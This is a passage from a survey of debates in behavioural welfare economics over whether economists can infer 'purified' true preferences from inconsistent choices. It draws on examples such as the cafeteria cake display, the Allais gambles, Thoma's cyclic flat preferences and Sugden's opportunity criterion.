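Hausman's comment describes a customer like Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is in front. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, but occasionally binges on sugar and deeply regrets it afterwards. Hausman infers that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that Joe would prefer fruit if he were fully rational. The evidence is Joe's concerns and regrets, and the common knowledge that sugar binges are unhealthy. Hausman says none of this requires an inner agent who weighs everything up.

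Infante and colleagues retell the story without the loaded word "binges". Their Joe always says that his health and appearance matter a lot, but so do life's small pleasures, such as a creamy cake when he is hungry. He admires people who keep their resolutions but also thinks there should be room for spontaneity. Seeing the cake at the counter, he decides that this is a day for cake. Later, no longer hungry and looking at his waistline in the mirror, he deeply regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have stood at the counter regretting that he had to eat the cheaper fruit.

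Joe's regret in front of the mirror therefore doesn't show that he was wrong at the counter. Hausman says that Joe himself can confirm or dispute an account of what matters most to him. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe may confirm one account at the mirror and another at the counter.

This reply shows that Hausman needs more evidence than he gives, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about everyone who fits his description. Someone else might regret the cake every time and never regret the fruit, and judge the matter the same way at the counter as at the mirror. A director could accept what he says without any theory about his mind. The critics have always accepted such cases of acknowledged self-control failure.

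Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to do this, because of a well-known effect called preference reversal. An experimenter can ask someone to choose between two options or to price each separately, and neither method is obviously biased. Yet people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down.

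By 2022 Hausman had become much more doubtful. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, he describes a friend, a borderline diabetic, who ate two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and confessed it the next morning. They both judged she had made a mistake. But she had known what she was eating, and Hausman asks whether her judgement at dinner was mistaken or merely different. Her real self may be the cautious woman of the next morning, or she may really be a lover of good food who has never overcome an ascetic upbringing.

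Hausman contrasts her with Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. Gertrude's mistake is easy to identify, because she would have left the wine alone if she had known the facts. When the supposed flaw is in the preference itself, Hausman now thinks that policies to correct it rest on "presumptuous and hard-to-justify assumptions" about what people secretly prefer. The mousse story would also support the critics' argument. Hausman still supports some nudges, but he bases them on general rules about what is prudent.

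### Attitudes that fit together

In *The econ within or the econ above*, Beck (2023) thinks that Hausman and his critics could exchange examples indefinitely because the defenders of purification have never defined purified preferences. He offers a definition based on a distinction between two ideas of rationality.

An attitude, such as a belief, an intention or a preference, is procedurally rational if the person reached it by reasoning correctly. Structural rationality concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together, however she came to have them.

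To show that someone can deliberate correctly and still end up with irrational beliefs, Beck imagines an eccentric billionaire who will pay you a huge sum to hold three beliefs that can't all be true. They might be that it is raining, that the street is wet whenever it rains, and that the street is dry. If you could use the money to save humanity, correct deliberation might lead you to accept the offer and adopt the beliefs, but there would still be something irrational about holding all three.

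Infante and colleagues rely on the procedural idea when they argue that a person's preferences could be consistent only because of how she reasons. On the structural idea, her attitudes might fit together by luck, or because a friend pointed out where they clashed. An economist who uses the structural idea doesn't have to describe the correct form of reasoning or suppose that anyone uses it.

Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes met every requirement of structural rationality but otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual ones. He compares purification to tidying a room, whereas the critics picture it as peeling an onion to find the rational agent inside.

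The philosopher John Broome has formulated several requirements of this kind. His instrumental requirement covers a person who, at a given time,

- intends to achieve some end,
- believes that a certain action is a means implied by that end, and
- believes that it is up to her whether she takes that action.

Rationality requires someone who intends an end also to intend any action she believes is necessary for it and up to her. If you intend to buy an apple, and believe that you have to go to the market to do so and that going is up to you, you should intend to go to the market.

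Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is up to him. If he still intends to take the cake, he violates the requirement. Replacing that intention with an intention to take the fruit would remove the conflict without changing his other attitudes. Beck therefore reaches Hausman's conclusion that Joe's purified preference is for fruit, without assuming an inner agent.

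The conclusion depends heavily on what Joe believes about the means. One slice of cake won't ruin anyone's health, and if Joe knows this, he can intend to stay healthy and still take the cake without violating any requirement. The critics' version of Joe, who leaves room for small pleasures, is probably in this position, so under Beck's definition the director has no reason to correct him.

It works better for Aby, another of Beck's examples, who intends to save for retirement but fails to sign up for her firm's plan. If she believes that saving means signing up, the closest coherent version of her has signed up. An economist who believed in inner rational agents would agree that Aby should be in the plan, but would have to add that a rational Aby inside her had been trying to join all along.

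Beck also needs to explain why a person would regard her own incoherence as a mistake. He assumes that she endorses the requirements of structural rationality. This is plausible in Aby's case, since hardly anyone is content to have a goal and neglect what they believe is necessary to achieve it. It is less plausible that most people want all their preferences to be coherent, and Joe might see no point in it.

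The account has a larger gap, because the instrumental requirement, like most requirements philosophers have formulated, applies only to the attitudes a person has at one time. A customer who takes cake on Monday, when it is in front, and fruit on Tuesday, after the director has moved the food, may have coherent attitudes on both days. To find fault with her, Beck would need requirements that connect her attitudes on different days, and he acknowledges that philosophers still have to work these out. For now, Beck can use his account to correct people who are in conflict with themselves, but not the people with whom the debate about nudges began, who simply go along with the display.

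### How close is closest?

Beck needs the closeness condition because without it an economist could make almost anyone coherent by deleting most of what they believe and want, leaving few attitudes that could conflict. But he relies on an intuitive idea of closeness, and leaves open how to count attitudes, whether dropping one is a bigger change than altering it, and whether some should count for more than others.

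Beliefs are hard to count. Someone who believes that the solar system has fewer than nine planets presumably also believes that it has fewer than 11, and fewer than 198. If she gives up the first belief, it is unclear how many she has lost. Beck suggests instead counting the changes an economist would have to make. Suppose the person believes that there are fewer than nine planets, that there are more than the square root of 81, and that the square root of 81 is nine. Dropping any one of these beliefs restores consistency, so the economist needs to make only one change, however many other beliefs the person loses as a result.

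An example from Sugden raises the problem of importance. Suppose someone has five attitudes. Three are consistent with one another, and so are the other two, but the two groups conflict. Keeping the three is the smaller change if every attitude counts equally, but the three might be passing desires and the two might be her deepest values.

Beck replies that when structural rationality lets us choose which attitude to change, the choice is usually between attitudes of the same kind, such as two intentions. This reply doesn't help with Joe. His plan to stay healthy and his plan to have cake are both intentions, but he may have had one for 20 years and the other for 20 seconds. Abandoning either would satisfy Broome's requirement, so there may be more than one closest version of Joe.

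In practice, nobody can list all of a person's attitudes. An economist would have to look only at those that bear on the choice, and assume that resolving conflicts among them won't create worse ones elsewhere.

She would also have to assume that these other attitudes stay the same when the context changes. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) accepts this assumption for cafeterias, since moving the cake is unlikely to make anyone give up training for a marathon, but doubts it for larger policies. Many people objected when Ljubljana planned to close its city centre to cars, but approval was high after the change. Perhaps the objectors had feared that shops would close and then saw them stay open. But living with the change may also have altered how much they enjoyed being outdoors or minded a slower journey. In that case, the opposition and the later approval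 might each have been consistent with the other things people wanted at the time.

### Whose preferences are they?

The closest coherent version of Joe is a hypothetical person, even if an economist could identify him. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) asks why that person's preferences should count as Joe's own.

Thoma argues that defenders of latent preferences face a dilemma. If they say that these preferences are actual states of mind, they bring back the implausible idea that everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement. If they say that the preferences are hypothetical, it is unclear how these relate to the person's present view of her own good. For example, Thoma imagines that if she knew all publicly available information, she would no longer want to read and learn, but this has no bearing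 on whether reading is worth her while now.

Beck can answer that example. His method makes people coherent without making them omniscient, so the closest coherent version of someone who loves learning will normally love it too. But the general problem remains that if getting what you prefer is good for you only because you prefer it, you gain nothing when somebody satisfies a preference you don't have.

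Beck replies by adopting the evidential account. If preferences only indicate what is good for a person, the preferences she would have if she were coherent may indicate it too. He calls the principle he needs Evidential Extension. It concerns a person's actual situation, in which her attitudes are incoherent, and a hypothetical one that differs only in that her attitudes are coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. According to the principle, if her preferences in the hypothetical situation are a good guide to her welfare there, they are also a good guide to her welfare in the actual situation.

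Beck considers the objection that an incoherent person might misuse the thing her coherent counterpart would want. Given an apple, she might swap it for a chocolate bar and even pay extra to do so. He answers that the principle implies only that eating the apple would be good for her. If she would trade it away, persuading her of its merits would be wiser than giving it to her.

That is a fair answer about apples, which are nutritious whatever the person eating them thinks. But other things do us good partly because we want them. Suppose a man intends to keep up an old friendship and believes that this means going to his friend's party, but doesn't intend to go. His coherent counterpart would go and enjoy it. If someone talked the actual man into going, he might be bored. The counterpart's preference is weaker evidence of what would be good for the actual man here, because the change that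 made him coherent also changed how much he would enjoy the party.

The principle also poses a problem for economists who want to stay neutral about what is good for people. Beck has no theory of welfare from which to derive it. He supports both it and the evidential account generally by appealing to what he calls platitudes, widely shared beliefs about what makes a life go well. He admits that a full defence would need evidence that people share these beliefs. He also says that some defenders of purification may not welcome even these minimal commitments, since they wanted to avoid taking any view on welfare.

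If someone always prefers a diet full of cake, knows the facts and has coherent attitudes, Beck treats her preference as stronger evidence than the general belief that healthy eating is good for people. He would probably defer to Jane, who enjoys her cake and doesn't much want to live to a great age. He compares such preferences to the opinions of an expert, which we can trust without knowing how the expert arrived at them.

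The comparison with a weather forecaster has a weak point. We trust a forecaster because we can check her forecasts against the weather. To check whether coherent preferences are a reliable guide to welfare, we would need another way to tell how well people's lives are going. Beck has only the shared beliefs for this, and they help least when people disagree about how to trade enjoyment against health.

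### Leaving some questions open

Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) replies to Sugden without looking for a more coherent version of each person. Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, which concern things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, which concern how to get them. Nobody else can tell you how much you like the taste of apples, but you can be wrong about what is in a box of fruit, as Norma was. Bernheim thinks economists should defer to people's direct judgements, and to their indirect judgements when these are correctly informed.

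Thoma explains that, in Bernheim's earlier work, a choice counts as a mistake only if the person based it on a picture of her options that conflicts with information available to her, and would have chosen differently without that error. An economist therefore shouldn't correct someone who made the right choice for the wrong reason.

After removing mistakes of this kind, Bernheim ranks one option above another only if the person never reverses her choice between them. Sugden thinks this approach also assumes an inner rational agent. In Thoma's wording of his challenge, Sugden asks why the measure of people's welfare should be independent of context if their choices depend on it.

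Thoma answers on Bernheim's behalf that people often have no overall preference until they have to choose. They then construct one from more basic desires, such as wanting to eat well, stay healthy and save money. These desires are often too vague to rank every pair of options. If a customer always takes fruit over a stale roll, the fruit probably serves her desires better however she weighs them. If she switches between cake and fruit when the display changes, her desires probably don't determine which is better, and both choices may be reasonable. Bernheim himself denies that unambiguous choices reveal a true preference that existed before the choice.

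*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* illustrates the method with an example based on one of Bernheim's. Simon has standing-room tickets for a football match. He would sell them for €20 when he is thinking about his career and for €30 when he is thinking about how much fun the match will be. When he mistakenly believes that the tickets are for seats, he wants €100. The economist discards the €100 figure and, as with the coffee mug, does not narrow the range between €20 and €30.

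Bernheim's approach is probably the best reply to the claim that rational people may have no complete ranking of their options, because it accepts the gaps in the ranking. It also doesn't rely on hidden preferences. But the cafeteria director still can't use it to decide where to put the cake.

Thoma's defence also assumes that people's basic desires are fairly stable. Sugden suspects that these change with the context too. If he is right, more of people's choices will conflict, and Bernheim's method will give less and less guidance. Thoma also questions whether economists should correct even mistakes about means. If economists respect people's autonomy by deferring to them about what is ultimately good for them, even though they may be wrong, it isn't clear why economists should overrule them about how to get it.

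### True preferences that depend on context

In *Permissible preference purification*, Måns Abrahamson argues that even if the critics are right that people's true preferences sometimes depend on context, economists can still use true preferences as their standard, as long as they establish the source of each context-dependent choice before correcting it. He thinks knowing the source will sometimes be enough for a definite judgement about the person's welfare.

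Imagine three customers who always take whichever dish is in front. Ann is short-sighted and can't make out what is at the back. Ben sees both dishes, but he enjoys food less when he has had to reach for it. Carla also sees both, has no strong reason to choose either, and takes the one that catches her eye. The till would record the same purchases for all three. If Ann would choose fruit whenever she could see everything, the director can help her by moving the fruit forward or putting up a larger sign. Ben isn't making a mistake, so it would be odd to correct him. Carla is the hard case, because she hasn't overlooked anything and the position of the food doesn't affect how much she enjoys it.

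Abrahamson's proposal avoids a central part of the critique. The inner rational agent was only a name for a supposed ability to form judgements that do not vary with context. An economist who lets true preferences depend on context doesn't need to assume that people have this ability.

The economist still has to decide which sources count as errors. Ann's poor eyesight is an easy case, and so are false beliefs about what is in a dish. To call Carla's choice an error, the economist would have to say how much the look of a cake should influence a hungry person, which is the kind of judgement the critics say nobody has justified. She could instead accept that Carla truly prefers whatever is in front of her. Carla would then get what she prefers under either display, and the director could choose the cheaper one.

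## Once errors are removed, is there a single set of preferences left?

Carla took whichever dish caught her eye, and the economist could not find an error to correct. A defender of purification might reply that a rational person would have a definite preference between cake and fruit, so the economist should work out what Carla's would be. Thoma argues that this reply fails even if rationality does require a definite preference.

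Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that expected utility theory is the correct theory of rational choice. On that theory, people ought to have precise preferences, meaning rankings that are complete, consistent and the same in every context. But many people are what she calls fuzzy, because their attitudes are vague or unsettled. Fuzzy people may be able to make their preferences precise in several ways, and neither the theory nor anything they already want may favour one way over the others.

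The mistake Thoma calls the "precision fallacy" is to infer that because people ought to have precise preferences, an economist can measure their welfare precisely before they have formed any. A university may require every student to choose a main subject by the second year, but the registrar can't find out the main subject of a student who hasn't chosen one yet.

Thoma's argument works even if a rational person must rank everything, which Infante and colleagues had denied. It also applies to defenders of purification who don't believe in an inner rational agent. Thoma thinks the most plausible version of purification starts from the desires and commitments a person really has, and asks which preferences would serve them best. A preference can then be mistaken by the person's own standards. But the person's desires and commitments may support several consistent rankings equally well.

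### Three flats in a circle

Suppose someone is looking for a flat and cares about its size, the commute and how close it is to nature. Thoma describes three flats.

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She compares them two at a time and prefers whichever has more advantages. She prefers D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because E is larger and closer to nature. But she prefers C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature, so her preferences form a cycle.

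She can break the circle by reversing any one of the three comparisons. Scoring the flats shows what each reversal would imply about her priorities. If each flat gets one to three points for each attribute, with three for the best, every flat totals six. Counting one attribute double breaks the tie.

| Attribute that counts double | C | D | E | Ranking | Comparison she reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
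| Nature | 9 | 7 | 8 | C, E, D | D over C |
| Commute | 8 | 9 | 7 | D, C, E | E over D |
| Size | 7 | 8 | 9 | E, D, C | C over E |

All three rankings are consistent, and each keeps two of her three original preferences. But each puts a different flat at the top. The other possible rankings each reverse two of her preferences, so they are further from what she started with.

This is a problem for Beck, who defines a person's purified preferences as those of the closest coherent version of her. If closeness depends on how many of these preferences she keeps, she has three closest versions, and they would rent different flats. An economist could choose between them if the person had already decided that, say, nature matters most, but Thoma argues that she may never have decided this.

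All the flats score six because the scale is crude, so a defender can't infer from the tie that the woman is indifferent between them. If she were exactly indifferent between C and D, she would prefer a slightly larger version of D to C. Thoma asks us to imagine that D's building has flats of many sizes, and that the largest is clearly better than C. If the woman's preferences were precise, there would be an exact size at which a flat in that building became better than C. In practice, there may be a range of sizes for which her attitudes don't determine which flat is better.

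### Vague tastes and unsettled attitudes to risk

The woman knows what a short commute is and is unsure only how much it matters. A desire can also be vague in itself. Suppose she wants a flat with tasteful fixtures and doesn't care how tasteful they are beyond that. Now imagine a row of a hundred flats that differ only in their fixtures. The first is clearly tacky and the last clearly tasteful, but each differs from the next by something as small as one ornate golden door handle.

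She can't believe that a single door handle makes the difference between a tacky flat and a tasteful one, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring flats. Yet she prefers the last flat to the first. This breaks the rule of transitivity, because if every flat were as good as the next, the first would be as good as the last. To be consistent, she must prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere in the row. She could choose the 40th flat or the 60th as that point, and an economist who chose for her would not be discovering anything about her taste.

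Thoma sees two ways to understand what rationality would require of a person whose idea of taste is vague. The person might have to replace that idea with an exact one, or might keep it, draw an arbitrary line and stick to it. Thoma thinks the arbitrary line fits better with means paternalism, because an economist who tells people that their desires are too vague is criticising their ends.

Attitudes to risk can be unsettled too. Someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 in the Allais puzzle can become consistent by switching to 1 and 3, which is more cautious, or to 2 and 4, which is less cautious. The right answer may depend on more than how much the larger prize would add to her life. Thoma points out that expected utility theory also allows for a "pure" attitude to risk, meaning a dislike of taking chances as such. Someone who values every extra dollar equally could choose Gambles 1 and 3 without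 violating any axiom.

So an economist who knew exactly how much a person values each prize would still need to know how much that person minds risk. Thoma hypothesizes that there is often no psychological fact that settles this for people who make the Allais choices. She doesn't claim that all inconsistency comes from unsettled preferences; some people may know quite well what they want and still choose badly.

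### Leaving the gaps or filling them

Economists who overlook fuzziness in preferences may correct people who have done nothing against their own interests. Suppose a man favours a small flat in town on Monday and a large one near the woods on Tuesday. If his desires do not determine a ranking of the two, and he loses nothing by changing his mind, he has not acted against his own interests. But an economist who assumes he has a precise ranking will count one of these choices as a mistake, and may recommend a policy to prevent it. Thoma adds that such policies usually target a particular choice, such as buying sugary snacks at the checkout, and do little to make people more consistent overall.

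Economists also have to choose one of the possible rankings, and Thoma suspects they tend to choose according to their own values. People who discuss nudging often assume, without a model to support it, that consumers really prefer the healthier of two options. She also thinks that using prospect theory to correct risky choices, as Bleichrodt and colleagues do, imposes a neutral attitude to risk on people who may not share it.

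Thoma sees two possible responses. One is for economists to accept incomplete welfare rankings, as Bernheim and Rangel do. Economists would then recommend fewer interventions, but they could still give advice when a person's interests are clear. For example, a small flat with a long commute, far from nature, is worse than C, D and E however the woman weighs the three attributes. Thoma cites work by Bernheim and others on pension defaults as a case where such a ranking is complete enough to guide policy. One obstacle is that few practitioners are familiar with the method.

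The alternative is to keep precise rankings and openly fill the gaps with values that are not the person's own, such as health or the good of other people. Thoma has some sympathy for this, because if a person's own interests allow either choice, a policy that favours one for other reasons does not go directly against those interests. But economists would have to admit that they were no longer just helping people reach their own goals. Thoma also thinks the choice of values should be under democratic control.

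Beck takes a modest form of this second approach when several versions are equally close. To choose between Joe's plan to eat cake and his plan to stay healthy, Beck would appeal to the widely shared belief that health is good for people.

This may be reasonable for Joe, but it wouldn't help with the flats, because there is no widely shared belief that living near nature matters more than a short commute. Even in Joe's case, Beck accepts that eating the cake might strengthen his preference for it and end the tie. The closest coherent Joe would then prefer cake, although the tiebreaker had favoured fruit the day before.

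### Four axioms that conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, state four axioms for the principles that economists use to infer welfare from choices. They write *C*<sub>γ</sub> for the ranking a person reveals by her choices in context γ, and ≻<sub>γ</sub> for the ranking that measures her welfare in that context.

- **Normative individualism.** One option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it over the other in at least one context. If she would choose it in every context, it is better for her.
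- **Choice context-independence.** She makes the same choices in every context, so *C*<sub>γ</sub> = *C*<sub>γ′</sub> for any two contexts γ and γ′.
- **Normative context-independence.** What is better for her is the same in every context, so ≻<sub>γ</sub> = ≻<sub>γ′</sub>.
- **Consumer sovereignty.** In each context, whatever she chooses is better for her there, so *C*<sub>γ</sub> = ≻<sub>γ</sub>.

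The conflict arises as follows.

1. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes fruit over cake wherever the two dishes stand. By normative individualism, fruit is better for her under every display. All four axioms hold, and the economist has no need to choose between them.
2. Now suppose she takes whichever dish is in front. Choice context-independence is false.
3. Normative individualism no longer gives an answer, because she chooses each dish in some context and neither in all of them.
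4. By consumer sovereignty, cake is better for her when the cake is in front, and fruit is better when the fruit is in front.
5. By normative context-independence, the same dish must be better for her under both displays. This contradicts step 4, so the economist must give up one of these two axioms.

Thaler and Sunstein give up consumer sovereignty because they think people make mistakes. Sugden gives up normative context-independence. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the conflict by drawing no conclusion when a person's choices are inconsistent.

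After giving up consumer sovereignty, the director still doesn't know where to put the cake. She could hold that cake is better for the customer under both displays, or that fruit is, and either view satisfies normative individualism and normative context-independence.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find the same difficulty in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people, 72 percent chose the certain programme. When another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, only 22 percent chose it. An economist may insist that a person should have the same attitude to risk under both descriptions,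 but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that the economist can't know in advance whether that attitude should be cautious or bold.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, the original paper on these axioms, is subtitled "an impossibility result" but concludes only that a general method for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones "might be impossible". This caution is justified because the contradiction follows almost immediately when choices vary, and defenders of purification never accepted such a strict form of consumer sovereignty, which would imply that Gertrude was better off drinking the poisoned wine.

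The defenders still need to give a reason to believe that a person's welfare ranking stays the same when her choices change; without one, they are assuming it. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, add that economists who define welfare in advance may violate normative individualism as well. They might, for instance, rank saving above spending for someone who would never choose to save.

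### Savage's third question

Pointing out these conflicts to people and seeing what they do can show whether their attitudes settle them. Savage tested himself this way. He kept Gamble 1 and gave up Gamble 4 because he would not exchange a sure $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. But Infante and colleagues quote him admitting that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original choices.

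Savage ended up with Gambles 1 and 3, whereas the numerical correction described earlier ended up with 2 and 4. He may have valued the larger prize less than the person in that example did. But the two methods can also disagree about the same person. In the example, $500,000 had a utility of 1 for her and $2,500,000 a utility of 1.3. With the same weighting function, she would treat a ten-in-eleven chance as if it were about 72 percent. The gamble in Savage's question would then be worth about 0.72 × 1.3, or 0.94, which is less than the 1 she gets from the sure $500,000. She would therefore keep the sure $500,000 and, if she followed Savage's reasoning, choose Gambles 1 and 3.

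The numerical correction uses the true probability, which makes the same gamble worth about 0.91 × 1.3, or 1.18. It therefore favours Gambles 2 and 4. Both methods make her preferences consistent, but they produce opposite preferences.

A defender of the correction could object that Savage asked himself a biased question, because one option was certain and people give certainty too much weight. But whether they do is the point in dispute. Savage had already answered a question in which nothing was certain, the choice between Gambles 3 and 4, and he discarded that answer.

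### Arguing with people about the Allais gambles

Savage was defending his own theory, so he may not be typical. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) tested how other people would respond, using a small group and hypothetical versions of the Allais gambles. The experiment concerned Savage's sure-thing principle, which is roughly that a choice between two gambles should not depend on outcomes that are the same in both, such as those of the 89 tickets Savage disregarded.

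After choosing, each person read an argument for obeying the principle if they had violated it, or for violating it if they had obeyed it. They all then chose again, and violating the principle was still the most common pattern.

Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people and real incentives to choose carefully. The violations again persisted despite the arguments. Some people may still have changed their minds, since switches in opposite directions can leave the overall pattern stable, and others may have repeated their answers out of stubbornness. But these results make it hard to argue that most people who violate Savage's principle would change their choices once somebody explained it to them.

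People who choose Gambles 1 and 4 may have had a reason for their choices. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* distinguishes violations that come from misperceiving probabilities from those that express a true preference, such as a wish to avoid regret. A woman who turns down a guaranteed $500,000 and wins nothing knows that her choice lost her the money. If she takes Gamble 4 instead of Gamble 3 and wins nothing, she would almost certainly have won nothing with Gamble 3 either. If she cares about this difference, she can choose Gambles 1 and 4 without misperceiving the odds.

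### Letting people choose the rule first

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts two approaches. Humphrey and Kruse's approach confronts people directly, while the other first asks them whether they endorse the axioms in the abstract. Nielsen and Rehbeck developed the second approach in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), using a laboratory experiment with 110 people and prizes of up to $30.

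They first presented six axioms as rules, illustrated with coloured circles, and asked people whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them. For example, if someone picked transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C, the rule could automatically choose A over C for her. Someone who did not pick the rule would choose between A and C herself. These decisions could affect their pay, so people had a financial reason to pick only the rules they wanted to follow.

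Participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. When someone broke a rule she had picked, the researchers showed her the rule and her choices together. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do some of both, or leave the conflict as it was.

People picked the rules about 85 percent of the time. To check that people weren't just agreeing to whatever they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. People picked these about 10 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck report in an appendix that 60 percent of participants picked all six real rules and 64.5 percent picked none of the reversed ones.

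People who had picked a rule to follow broke it about as often as those who had not. When those who had picked a rule saw that their lottery choices broke it, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 percent, and kept both in just over a third.

This is good evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The participants had picked the rules themselves and could have dropped them when the conflict appeared. Nielsen and Rehbeck do not conclude that violations are mistakes in general, and the unresolved third is a reason for caution. Like Savage, the people in that third still felt drawn to their original choices, but unlike him, they did not revise those choices to fit the rule.

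This experiment and Humphrey and Kruse's asked about different things, which may explain why their results also seem to conflict. The 47 percent is an average over six rules, some of which are very hard to reject, such as choosing a lottery that gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount, or making the same choice whenever the same two lotteries come up. Another of the six, branch independence, is much closer to the principle at issue in the Allais gambles. People might readily correct a choice of a plainly worse lottery and still defend their choice of Gambles 1 and 4. Asking people to endorse a rule in advance may also make them more reluctant to abandon it later.

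Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online experiment on a single axiom, independence, and also tested whether participants could resist a tempting but wrong answer to a puzzle. People with lower scores on this test were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom, and those who did so decided very quickly. One would expect them to take longer if they had reasoned carefully to a better answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the speed could reflect a strong preference, but they treat the analysis as only suggestive. Some people may instead have simply gone along with the rule on the screen.

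### Do people who revise end up agreeing?

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, a decision closer to those financial advisers deal with. They then showed the students which of their choices conflicted with the axioms of expected utility theory and let them reconsider.

On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with all but one of the axioms. The exception involved a counterfactual reference point, roughly an outcome that might have happened and that people compare with what they get. This comparison is reminiscent of the regret that might lead someone to keep both Allais choices.

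The procedure is meant to give economists a better measure of what people want than their first answers do. Benjamin says a key assumption is that updated, "reasoned" choices are the better guide. This is plausible when students misunderstood an investment at first, since they know more the second time. It is less obviously true when they understood both descriptions but felt differently about them.

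People can become consistent and still have different preferences. One student might revise all her choices to be more cautious and another might revise hers to be bolder, and both could satisfy every axiom. In the Allais gambles, if everyone who chose 1 and 4 agreed to become consistent, half could settle on 1 and 3 and half on 2 and 4. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47 percent figure doesn't show which of their conflicting choices people changed.

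An economist who wants to correct someone else's choices needs to know how often people revise their choices and in which direction. Even if nearly everyone who revised settled on Gambles 1 and 3, this would be only indirect evidence about a person who had not yet reconsidered, because she might be an exception.

### Does revision uncover a preference or make one?

Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation of an axiom that a person would not maintain once she fully understood the axiom and her own choices. By this definition, Savage was right to say that he had corrected an error, but it doesn't follow that the error was his preference for Gamble 4. Someone who has accepted two dinner invitations for the same evening has made a mistake. She can correct it by cancelling either one, and accepting the one she cancels need not have been wrong in itself.

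Sometimes revision seems to uncover what a person wanted. If she picks a lottery that gives her a worse chance of every prize, and switches as soon as she notices, she presumably wanted the better chances from the start. The choice has only one sensible correction. The flats and the Allais gambles are different because she could become consistent in several ways, and the one she takes may depend on what she happens to think about first.

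Researchers could test this by asking some of the people who chose Gambles 1 and 4 to consider Savage's question, with its sure $500,000, and asking others to consider a similar question in which both options were risky. If both groups settled on the same gambles in similar proportions, that would suggest they were uncovering preferences they already had. If the group that considered Savage's question settled on 1 and 3 much more often, the question would probably have helped create the preference.

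Kahneman's informal study of lost theatre tickets comes fairly close to such a test. People tended to reach the same answer whichever loss they considered first, which suggests that they had a settled view. This did not happen with every pair of questions he tried.

Even if revision creates a preference, an adviser may have good reason to respect it. Suppose a client thinks through the Allais gambles with her financial adviser and chooses 1 and 3. The adviser can follow her decision without knowing whether she discovered a preference or formed one, because she made the decision herself. Thoma would add that if the client settled on 1 and 3 arbitrarily, just to be consistent, 2 and 4 might have served her equally well. Her decision therefore does not show that 2 and 4 would have been worse for her.

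Thoma observes that economists would not need models that purify preferences if they could ask everyone to make their preferences precise, but that this would be impractical on a large scale. The doctor of the unconscious patient cannot ask her at all, and has only her inconsistent answers to a survey. If she were awake, she might revise those answers cautiously and refuse the operation, or boldly and accept it. The doctor can calculate a consistent set of utilities from her answers, but if her attitudes left the matter open, he cannot calculate which choice she would have made. He still has to decide whether to operate, and will have to rely partly on a judgement other than hers about how much risk is reasonable.

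## What could replace purified preferences as a standard?

The doctor has to decide before the unconscious patient's attitudes become clearer, and the cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter. Critics of purification have proposed several standards to replace purified preferences in such decisions. A useful standard would help a well-meaning director arrange the food and give customers grounds for complaint against a director who set out to exploit them.

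Suppose the cafeteria makes more money on cake than on fruit. The director puts the cake in front and releases an artificial smell of baking, although the cakes arrive frozen. Both dishes stay on sale at their usual prices, and cake sales go up. Someone who believes in latent preferences could object that the customers really wanted fruit, but anyone who has given up that belief needs a different objection.

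### More opportunity, whatever people do with it

Sugden proposes a standard based on what people are able to choose instead of what they truly prefer. He set it out in 2004 in *The opportunity criterion* and developed it in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*. A person's opportunity set contains everything she could get if she chose to, such as all the lunches she could buy with the money in her pocket. Sugden thinks having more opportunity is in her interest, whether or not her choices are consistent.

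For one person, the criterion ranks two sets of options only when one contains the other. It ranks a counter with cake, fruit and soup above one with only cake and fruit, but it doesn't rank cake and fruit against soup and salad. Moving the cake to the front leaves the customer with the same dishes to choose from, so the director may use either display. Banning the cake would reduce her customers' opportunities.

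Sugden's advice is meant for citizens who are working out which rules they could all accept, an approach known as contractarian, and not really for the director. Thaler and Sunstein, by contrast, write for a planner who wants to do people good. Sugden compares his role to that of a financial adviser with a 30-year-old client. The client doesn't know whether at 80 she will want to go on a world cruise, pay for care or leave her money to stray dogs. The adviser can still tell her that, other things being equal, a larger pension is better for her than a smaller one.

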